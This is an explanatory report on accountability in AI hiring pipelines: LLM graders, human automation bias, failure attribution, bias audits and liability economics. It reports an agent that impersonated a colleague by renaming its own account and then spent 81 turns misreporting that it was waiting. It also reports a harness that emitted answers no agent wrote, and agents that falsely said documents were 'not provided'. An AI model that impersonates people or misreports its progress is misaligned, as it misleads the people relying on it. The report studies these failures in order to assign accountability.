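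Instructions to be careful can make models less accurate when the information they receive is correct. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their existing knowledge, which reduced the repetition of false results from 75.4% to 67.6% but also cut accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every avoided error became a right answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the search results were wrong. Telling the models to verify conflicts with further tool calls reduced repetition less, to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy with correct results. Liu and Gao's best instruction did not work on new data, but checking each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model's gain was half as large and could have been chance.

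More reasoning has mixed effects. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, removing step-by-step reasoning increased confident wrong answers by 8.3 percentage points. But *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than ordinary models from the same families, and recovered no more often.

Hiding the score until the agent has made its own assessment may not make that assessment independent, because the score can leak through other evidence. In the money-laundering pipeline, the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen the score, which affected how many wallets it looked up. A simple classifier could tell high-scored cases from low-scored ones using such traces alone. Given one of each, it would pick out the high-scored one about 80% of the time. A hiring agent that researches high scorers more thoroughly would create the same problem, so the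 employer would have to hide the score from every step before the independent assessment.

### Language models as graders

An agent can correct a score only if it can assess applicants well itself. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with 441 marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant or not. An older classifier had labelled 219 correctly. GPT-4.1, without seeing the classifier's labels, correctly labelled 48 of the 222 messages the classifier had got wrong, but mislabelled 52 of the 219 the classifier had got right. Replacing the classifier's labels with GPT-4.1's would therefore have reduced the number of correct labels from 219 to 215.

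GPT-4.1 corrected 11.3% of the classifier's errors when it saw the classifier's wrong labels, compared with 21.6% when it did not see them. On messages the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a deliberately wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning to ignore earlier labels removed this drop in accuracy, but a similar warning did not help when the model graded a text on a numerical scale.

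Graders can also be consistent without being right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often models changed their verdict on two answers when the answers swapped places. On one benchmark, the rate ranged from 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts whenever the answers were in the same order, but changed 36.7% of them when the order changed. Anyone who checked only whether the model repeated its verdicts would have rated it among the best. The low rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that this bias is largely fixed in stronger models, although GPT-5.4 still changed 10.5% of its verdicts.

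*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested other biases in recommendations for academia, shopping and recruitment, and found that irrelevant cues swayed even strong models when the options were close in quality. In one test of a smaller DeepSeek model, adding a cue that suggested authority cut accuracy from 81% to 69%.

The screening procedure matters as well as the model. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) used 600 constructed pairs of CVs and jobs to compare a single judgement by one model with a two-agent procedure, designed to reflect candidates' ability to present and defend their qualifications. With GPT-5.5, the single judgement advanced 33.3% of applications and the two-agent procedure advanced 39.3%, although it also rejected some that the single judgement had advanced. When they reran the two-agent procedure, applications that only it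 had selected were less likely to advance again than those that both procedures had selected. Adding an agent can therefore give some applicants another chance while making their result depend more on luck.

### People between the score and the action

Many rules rely on a person to catch what the software misses. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States, in an experiment run by researchers at the University of Washington and Indiana University. Each participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two of the candidates were White, two were from one other racial group and equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Each participant completed four such rounds, the first without advice and the other three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The results for high-status jobs, such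 as nurse practitioner, were:

| AI recommendations | Estimated chance that a participant chose more White candidates than candidates from the other group |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Equal | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched its preferences almost exactly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were strongly influenced by some of them. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand shifted some choices by about 13%, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

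The four main candidates in the experiment were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't require anyone to choose a worse one. The experiment shows that people may not correct a bias between similar applicants, but not that they would reject an obviously better one. A reviewer who sees one short list at a time also has little chance of noticing a pattern across hundreds of lists.

In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the European Commission's summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025). In that experiment, improving the upstream model helped applicants more than relying on reviewers to tell good advice from bad.

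Radiologists made similar mistakes on a task with right answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real systems may make fewer or different errors, so these results do not predict accuracy in a hospital.

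*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, but also four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, and three of the nine found much weaker effects in similar conditions. Many of the other studies used online workers with little reason to be careful. Employers may therefore get better results from experienced recruiters who have enough time and answer for their mistakes, but they should measure this rather than assume it.

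### When a human check should count as a safeguard

A legal right to override a score does not ensure that people will correct a bad one. The EU AI Act requires that people can override high-risk systems, and under draft Commission guidelines described in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. But many participants in these experiments followed the AI's advice even though all of them could reject it. The ICO's case study of managers who only glanced at "red" candidates suggests the same thing happens at work.

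A stronger rule would require evidence that reviewers catch errors. An employer could give low scores to 50 applicants it knows are qualified and mix their applications into the recruiters' normal work, with a safeguard to prevent any of them from actually being rejected. If the recruiters overrode 40 of the 50 scores, the employer could estimate that they catch between about 67% and 89% of such errors. The test should also include correct low scores, because otherwise recruiters who override every low score would pass without improving the decisions.

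The result would show how much protection the check provides. At the strict cutoff in the earlier example, the pipeline rejected 1,000 qualified applicants. If reviewers caught 20% of those errors, 800 qualified applicants would still be rejected, compared with 200 if reviewers caught 80%. Spending one minute on each of the 8,600 proposed rejections would take about 143 hours, so an employer that schedules only ten hours has not provided a serious check.

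The integrator can run the same test on the agent much more cheaply, by replaying thousands of applications with altered scores whenever the agent or its instructions change. The vendor usually can't run either test, because it controls neither the recruiters nor the agent. But it can supply examples of its model's typical errors, which would be more realistic than scores the employer lowers at random.

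For routine monitoring, the employer could ask recruiters to record their own judgement on a sample of applications before they see the score. If a log shows only that recruiters approved 98% of proposed rejections, the employer can't tell whether they agreed after careful review or just copied the score. A log of their judgements before and after seeing the score would show which applicants a recruiter first wanted to interview and then rejected.

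## Can a failure be traced, and what can an audit see?

A log like that can show that a recruiter followed a bad score, but not why the score was bad. Finding out which component or step caused a failure is called failure attribution, and its importance varies across the four positions. It matters most when duties are divided by contribution, because nobody can apportion blame without knowing what each company contributed. A party that answers for the whole pipeline can pay compensation before the cause is known, but it still needs to find the cause later to recover money from a supplier or prevent the failure from recurring.

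### Reading, replaying and asking a model

The simplest way to trace a failure is to read the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

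Anyone who reads that log can find the step where the agent changed the name. But they can't tell from the log whether the run would have succeeded without that change, since the agent might still have written to the wrong person.

Replaying the run can answer that question. The investigator restores the system to its state just before a suspect step, corrects the step and lets the rest run again. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this idea into a definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the run after someone corrects what agent i did at step t. The mistake is decisive if:

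**Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0**

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose an applicant who should have scored 0.3 scores 0.15, and the cutoff is 0.2. When the investigator changes the score to 0.3, the agent advances her, so the score was decisive. But if the employer has also wrongly raised its cutoff to 0.4, as in the earlier example, correcting either error alone still leaves her below the cutoff, and an actual replay finds no decisive mistake. Zhang and colleagues' written definition avoids this by assuming that every later step also goes right. It would then blame the employer, simply because the employer set the cutoff before the vendor's model scored anyone. Dividing liability this way is arbitrary, though it may be a sensible way to decide where to start repairs.

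*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If a recruiter who is supposed to check every rejection approves the one based on the 0.15, the vendor caused the failure under the first definition, and the employer caused it under the second. Choosing between these definitions is much the same as choosing whether to place duties on the supplier or on whoever acts, so a technical method can't settle that legal dispute.

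A replay can also differ from the run it is meant to reproduce. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment and restarted each one, using a fixed set of actions and no language model. The restarted copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator that decided when a tool would fail. Saving it removed every difference. The final result was the same in every case, so an investigator who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem.

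When a pipeline includes a language model, an investigator may be unable to repeat a decision exactly and has to compare how often each outcome occurs across reruns. If an agent rejects an applicant in 18 of 20 reruns with the original score and in 6 of 20 with the corrected one, the bad score raised her chance of rejection from about 30% to about 90%. These results don't support a simple yes or no on whether the score caused the rejection.

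The cheapest method is to give the log to a language model and ask it to identify what caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake. In the third, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

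### How often models name the right culprit

To test these methods, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The agents were answering questions that required tools such as web search. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

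With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. Reading the whole log at once was more accurate than reading step by step for identifying the agent, but less accurate for finding the step. On the longest logs, of around 100 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero.

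Results have improved considerably since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) still used GPT-4o but gave it a procedure. The model maps which steps used information from which earlier ones and works back from the wrong answer to at most four suspect steps. It then judges, without rerunning anything, whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models with ordinary prompts.

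| Judge | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o with Liao and colleagues' procedure | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
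| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues used only 28 of the long logs, so small differences between the newer models mean little. But even the best judge models fail to identify the exact step about half the time on short logs and nearly two-thirds of the time on long ones. A court that relied on Claude Opus 5 to name the responsible component would blame the wrong one in a third of cases with short logs.

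Part of the weakness may be in how models report what they find. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models processing the logs. For one Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. An investigator could use this approach only with access to the model's internals.

Incomplete logs explain more of it. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs and the system's configuration. When they removed those two kinds of record, the judge's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% at naming the component and from 30% to 17% at finding the step. Letting the judge rerun parts of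 the system, with complete records, raised accuracy at finding the step from 30% to 33%. In this experiment, keeping the right records helped far more than rerunning parts of the system.

The labels are uncertain too. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that failures often come from several mistakes that compound, and that annotators usually can't rerun a system from the corrected step to check their answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts more than one expert reading of the same failure. Another benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids the problem by planting the fault. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers put one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. An integrator could test its own logs by planting a wrong score in a copy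 of its pipeline and asking an investigator to find it.

Attribution can be useful across many failures even when it is unreliable for individual ones. On the long logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often overall. An integrator could use that result to decide what to fix first, but an applicant could not use it to learn why she was rejected.

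### What tends to go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns across many failures. Six expert annotators helped develop the MAST taxonomy, which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories. The dataset contains 1,642 recorded runs from seven popular frameworks.

| Category | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats a step it has already finished | About 44% |
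| Coordination between agents | The conversation drifts away from the task | About 32% |
| Checking the result | A reviewer approves a wrong answer | About 24% |

If these shares carried over to hiring, much of the responsibility would fall on the integrator, which designs the system and decides how its parts communicate. But the frameworks mostly did tasks such as writing software. The labels also describe what went wrong in a run without proving what caused it to fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Cemri and colleagues also found frequent checking failures in runs that succeeded. A flaw that also appears in successful runs may be harmless or matter only in combination with something else.

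### An answer that no agent wrote

Who&When contains an example of a failure that crosses components. Its 58 long logs come from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four other agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs for error messages and found that in 26 of the 58 runs, the model provider's content filter had blocked the orchestrator and ended the run. The harness, the software that connects the agents, then issued a final answer that none of the agents had written.

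The error message in the record shows that the filter stopped the orchestrator. The answer appears in no agent's output, which shows that it came from the harness. The human labels identify neither the filter nor the harness, and in at least 21 of these runs they attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator.

Those labels may still be correct. A browsing agent may already have made a mistake that would have ruined the run anyway, and the only way to find out would be to replay the run without the filter. The published logs also omit the agents' inputs, so they may not show what triggered the filter. Even a complete log wouldn't be enough to decide whether the provider should have tuned its filter better or the developers should have made the harness return an error instead of an answer, because that depends on what each had a duty to do.

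The same thing could easily happen in hiring. Suppose an applicant's CV describes her work with victims of violence, a content filter blocks the agent from processing it, and the integrator's software treats a missing answer as a rejection. The vendor's score is accurate and the employer's cutoff is reasonable, but unless the integrator logs the error, an investigator will see a rejection and probably look for the cause in the score.

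Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs in detail, 88 of them from Who&When. The first error typically came about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 37 of the Who&When runs, the error began before the step that human experts had labelled decisive. One copy of Claude read each log and no person repeated the work, so the exact figures are less reliable than those from the search for error messages. They still suggest that if something reads the logs during a run, they often hold enough information to catch a failure as it happens.

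### When the agents belong to different companies

All of these investigators had the log of a complete system. In a pipeline with several suppliers, each company has only its own part.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) ran agents that each worked for a different person or organisation, had private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by sending messages. In more than 2,500 runs, no agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. The final records often did not show whose instruction an action came from. Some agents reported that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. An outsider could not tell such an error from a lie without logs of what each agent had done.

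Instructions are divided in the same way. The developer of a general-purpose model gives it a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that outranks the user's request, and companies that build on the model add their own. Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each company may see only the instructions it wrote. They tested six commercial models on 50 demographic groups. All six produced more biased descriptions when a person's group was given in the system prompt than when it was given in the user's message. The position could also change how the models ranked groups that needed help. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but an auditor who sees only the employer's instructions would still be testing different instructions from the ones the agent receives.

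An auditor of the hiring pipeline would need something from every party:

| Party | What the auditor needs | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general-purpose model | Version, system prompt, filter errors | The developer keeps its prompt confidential or has retired the version |
| Vendor | The model version behind each score, test results, dates of updates | The vendor cites trade secrets or has not kept old versions |
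| Integrator | Everything the agent received, what it did, any errors | The integrator logged only the agent's output |
| Employer | Cutoffs over time, recruiters' overrides, applicants' demographic data | The employer never recorded them |
| Job site | Data on who applied | The job site has no duty to share it |

Litigation doesn't always fill these gaps, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* found when the court let Workday withhold its bias tests.

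### Mapping the supply chain

Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, studied this problem in hiring. They reviewed research from three academic databases and analysed the EU AI Act, Colorado's original AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools. They found that bias can arise from a combination of components, so testing each component separately misses it. Even when someone finds the bias, no company sees enough of the pipeline to identify the cause. Even if the cause is known, the company that has to fix the problem may be unable to, because another company controls the faulty part.

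The paper doesn't test any pipelines, so it explains how tracing can fail but not how often it does. It also argues that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong. If the vendor, integrator and employer all gave their records to one auditor, the auditor could change the score or the cutoff and rerun the case. The auditor might not find the cause of every failure, but would be in roughly the position of Chen and colleagues, whose judges did much better with full records than with partial ones.

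An auditor also has to know which companies to ask. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify them from public documents. The researchers searched Google for news of deals and partnerships involving 36 developers of large models, for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model read more than 13,000 documents and recorded who supplied, funded or regulated whom. After merging duplicate names and dropping rarely mentioned organisations, the researchers had a map of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 connections, counting a connection again in each month it appeared. They tried to check 50 of the recorded relationships by hand. Forty-five were fully correct, one had the wrong status, and they could not verify the other four.

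The map can show suppliers that a contract wouldn't list. For example, it shows that IBM rents larger models from OpenAI when a client's application needs them, and that ByteDance has used OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. An IBM client could therefore depend on OpenAI without an agreement with it.

The map would be much less help with a hiring vendor. It covers large developers best and doesn't include private contracts. The filtered map also leaves out organisations with fewer than three entries, which could easily exclude a small company like Talenteria, whose website says it uses ChatGPT. Only the companies' own records can show which version of which model scored an applicant on a particular day.

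### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first US law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. An employer that uses a covered tool must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the law places no duties on vendors, who can cite trade secrets to decline to take part in an audit.

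The law audits the tool rather than the pipeline, and the city's rules let the auditor pool data from several employers. Pooling helps small employers with too few applicants to test alone, but it can also hide a problem at one of them:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.5 |
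| Pooled | 550 of 1,100 | 525 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

The small employer could publish the pooled ratio of 0.95 while selecting applicants from group B at half the rate of group A.

For tools that give scores, the rules compare how often each group scores above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. In the earlier example of a vendor testing a range of cutoffs, the median would be close to 0.4 if the two groups were the same size. The ratio at that cutoff was about 0.84, which passes the four-fifths test. An employer that rejected everyone below 0.6 would have a ratio of 0.72, which fails the test, but the audit would not show this.

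Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study that found published audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked (5%). The others may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, and it needn't publish its reasoning. The study called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Measuring how much an employer relies on its tool would settle many of these cases, but only the employer and its integrator can do that.

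Sharma and Molamohammadi also cite a review of 116 audits that found missing demographic data, unclear methods and unsuitable measures. Some audits reported the make-up of the group that advanced, which is weak evidence of whether the tool had filtered out qualified people.

Official checks also missed potential violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but candidates who never receive a notice are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

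### The missing records

Several of the duties proposed so far assume records that many companies don't keep:

| Duty | Record it depends on | Who would have to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn customers when an update changes scores | The model version behind every score, and old versions for comparison | Vendor |
| Justify the cutoff | Every cutoff used, with dates, and a sample of rejections that a recruiter has reviewed | Employer |
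| Explain why the agent departed from the rule | The agent's full inputs, actions and errors | Integrator |
| Compare results across employers | A way to recognise the same applicant at different employers, and a legal right to use it | Vendor or regulator |
| Divide liability by contribution | One case number that links all the companies' records | Everyone |

Much of this would be easy to do. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging the version of the system behind each decision, the settings and thresholds, the vendor's updates and any manual overrides. For one applicant, that is a few lines of text. If every company attached the same case number to its records, an investigator could combine them to see which score, cutoff and instruction led to the rejection.

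Those few lines would also let an integrator do some of the tracing without the vendor. It can replace a score of 0.15 with 0.3 and rerun its own agent to see whether the score decided the outcome. It needs the vendor only to find out why the model gave 0.15. To explain that, the vendor must still be able to run the old model, but if it rents the model, the developer may have already withdrawn it. Contracts could require the developer to give notice before withdrawing a version, so that the vendor has time to rescore a sample of past applications with the old and new versions.

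Access can be confidential. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court required a disputed trade secret to be shown to a regulator or judge, and an auditor could work under similar terms. Companies already have some duties to share information with each other, such as those in Article 25 of the EU AI Act, but a supplier can share only what it has recorded.

Privacy is a better reason to limit logging. A full record of the agent's inputs includes every applicant's CV, and data protection law discourages companies from keeping those indefinitely. But the Equifax settlement came more than four years after the alleged error, and logs deleted after six months would have been long gone. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the scores, versions, cutoffs and actions for as long as someone can bring a claim, and to keep complete applications only for a random sample and for any case in dispute.

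Companies may still prefer to keep no records because, as Reed and colleagues warned, monitoring can create evidence that a company knew about a problem. Courts could remove that advantage by presuming that a missing required record would have counted against the company that should have kept it. An integrator that had not logged its agent's errors would then have to prove that a blocked CV did not cause the rejection.

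## Which duties change what companies do

Holding a missing record against a company would work by changing what it expects to pay. Economists analyse accident law the same way. They assume that a company takes a precaution if it costs less than the damages or fines it avoids, then ask which rules lead to the right precautions.

The best-known test comes from the American legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the law should single out whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. In FindLaw's summary, a court would identify that party first and then treat it as the cause of the harm. In the CoreLogic case, the Second Circuit instead started from causation and asked how directly the company's conduct had led to the refusal.

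### Finding the cheapest avoider

Suppose a fault in a hiring pipeline has a 10% chance of causing £100,000 of harm. The vendor can cut that chance to 4% by spending £2,000 on testing its model. The employer can cut it to 6% by spending £3,000 on reviewing rejections. If both act, the chance falls to 2.4%. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) compares such options by adding the cost of care to the expected harm and looking for the lowest total.

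| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Vendor | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Employer | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Both | 5 | 2.4 | 7.4 |

The duty should fall on the vendor alone, although the risk is lowest when both the vendor and the employer act. Once the vendor has tested, the employer's review would cost 3 and prevent only 1.6 of expected harm. If the harm itself is above about 188, having both act costs the least, so leaving applicants' losses out of the calculation could wrongly make the employer's review look wasteful.

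The answer also depends on whether the vendor knows how the employer will use the score. If it doesn't, its testing may cut the chance only to 8%.

| Who takes care | Total if the vendor knows the use | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Vendor | 6 | 10 |
| Employer | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 7.4 | 9.8 |

Now the employer is the cheapest avoider. Reed and colleagues give a reason to expect this, which is that users understand best how they will use an AI system. But the lowest total cost is 6 when the vendor knows the use and 9 when it doesn't, so requiring the employer to tell the vendor is worthwhile if it costs less than 3. Filling in a form about the job, the cutoff and the degree of automation should cost much less than that.

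*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to predict every risky change that customers make to their models, and that strict duties could lead developers to ban changes altogether. A vendor that sells scores only for hiring has an easier task because it has far fewer uses to consider.

### When each company waits for the other

As in the earlier £90,000 example, dividing the damages can leave neither company with a reason to act. Suppose the vendor expects to pay 30% and the employer 70%. Testing would cost the vendor 2 and save it 1.8 (30% of 6). A review would cost the employer 3 and save it 2.8 (70% of 4). Neither company acts, so the total stays at 10. This happens whenever the vendor's share is between a quarter and a third.

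Making the cheapest avoider pay all the damages doesn't help if the companies can't tell which of them that is. A vendor that sees a 30% chance of paying all the damages will make the same calculation as one that expects to pay 30% of them. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) describe a "tragedy of common safety" in *Least-Cost Avoidance*. When either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows the other's costs, each party's care also lowers the other's expected liability, so both take too little care.

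One remedy Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa considered is a fine for failing to take care, even if no one is harmed. In the example, if the vendor were certain to be fined more than 2 for skipping the test, it would run the test regardless of what the employer did. Another remedy is to let a party that takes precautions recover costs from the other party that benefits. They favoured regulation, but they assumed an ideal regulator and set aside problems such as companies gaining influence over it.

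Their typical cases involve people who have no time to negotiate, such as the crews of two barges about to collide, but a vendor and an employer can agree in advance who will test. The problem is more likely to arise between an employer and the developer of the underlying model, because the two may have no contract.

Even if everyone takes care, some risk remains, which in the example is the 2.4% chance of harm after both the test and the review. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that legal systems have traditionally put this loss entirely on either the injurer or the victim, and examines rules that share it. If the vendor and employer owe nothing once they have done their checks, rejected applicants bear the whole loss, and neither company has to consider it when deciding how many applications to automate.

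### How a weak rule can lower safety

A company may also do less because the law requires another company to do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this with a regulator, a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. In hiring, the specialist could be a vendor that turns a rented language model into a scoring product. The order of moves is:

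1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the technology to a safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to β₁, and the companies share the revenue.

Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are:

**Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²**

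**Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²**

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the companies' costs. The squares make each further improvement cost more than the last. The specialist pays only for the safety it adds.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the equations give these results:

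| Rule | Safety after the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the generalist invests in safety because the specialist would otherwise sell a less safe product and earn less revenue for both of them. A minimum safety level of 0.49 removes that reason to invest. The generalist can do nothing because the specialist must make up the difference, and the final product is slightly less safe than it would be without the rule.

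With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 becomes the final level of safety, so a rule just above 0.375 causes a larger loss of safety, about a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't backfire, because the companies would have chosen 0.5 without a rule. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the model, some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the generalist's share is larger.

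A strong rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but in the table it leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules on both companies reach the same safety level and leave both better off than without regulation. The companies wouldn't reach that result without the rules, because if the generalist invested up to 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75. The generalist would then earn only 0.125, less than if it had invested 0.25. The rules let each company rely on the other to make the required investment.

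Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which companies invested in both performance and safety, and found both effects again. In another example, with three specialists, a safety minimum that applied only to specialists lowered safety in two of the three markets. Adding a minimum for the generalist prevented this.

The result assumes that everyone can measure safety on a single scale, that companies always obey the rules unless they leave the market, and that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. The last assumption fits an employer that adds a human review better than one that has to correct a biased model it can't retrain.

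The model also assumes that safer products bring in more revenue. Employers may pay for scores that identify good workers, but rejected applicants aren't the customers, and their losses may have little effect on sales. If the market gives companies no reason to protect applicants, companies make no voluntary effort that a weak rule could reduce. The risk that a weak rule backfires is therefore a greater concern for accuracy, which employers want anyway, than for harms that only applicants notice.

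### A model in which weak rules don't backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider that supplies several firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The provider invests in safety before negotiating its fees. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns.

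In Tsoy's model, a weak rule on the firms has no effect, and a stronger one raises safety unless it is so strict that companies leave the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model by Laufer and colleagues partly to that model's simpler costs and partly to its treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too. Tsoy's provider negotiates after it has invested, so cutting back on safety would reduce the fees it could charge. In the earlier model, the companies fix their shares before investing, and the generalist keeps its share even if it does nothing.

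The models support upstream duties more consistently. Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the provider may invest too little. Suppose extra testing costs a provider 6 and is worth 1 to each of ten customers. The testing is worth doing because the total benefit is 10, but a provider that can recover only half of that through higher fees gets 5 back and won't pay for it. Requiring a moderate level of safety from the provider can correct this underinvestment.

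In an extension of Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider leaves safety and profits unchanged, because the provider charges higher fees to cover its new costs. Adding new liability can raise safety, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest.

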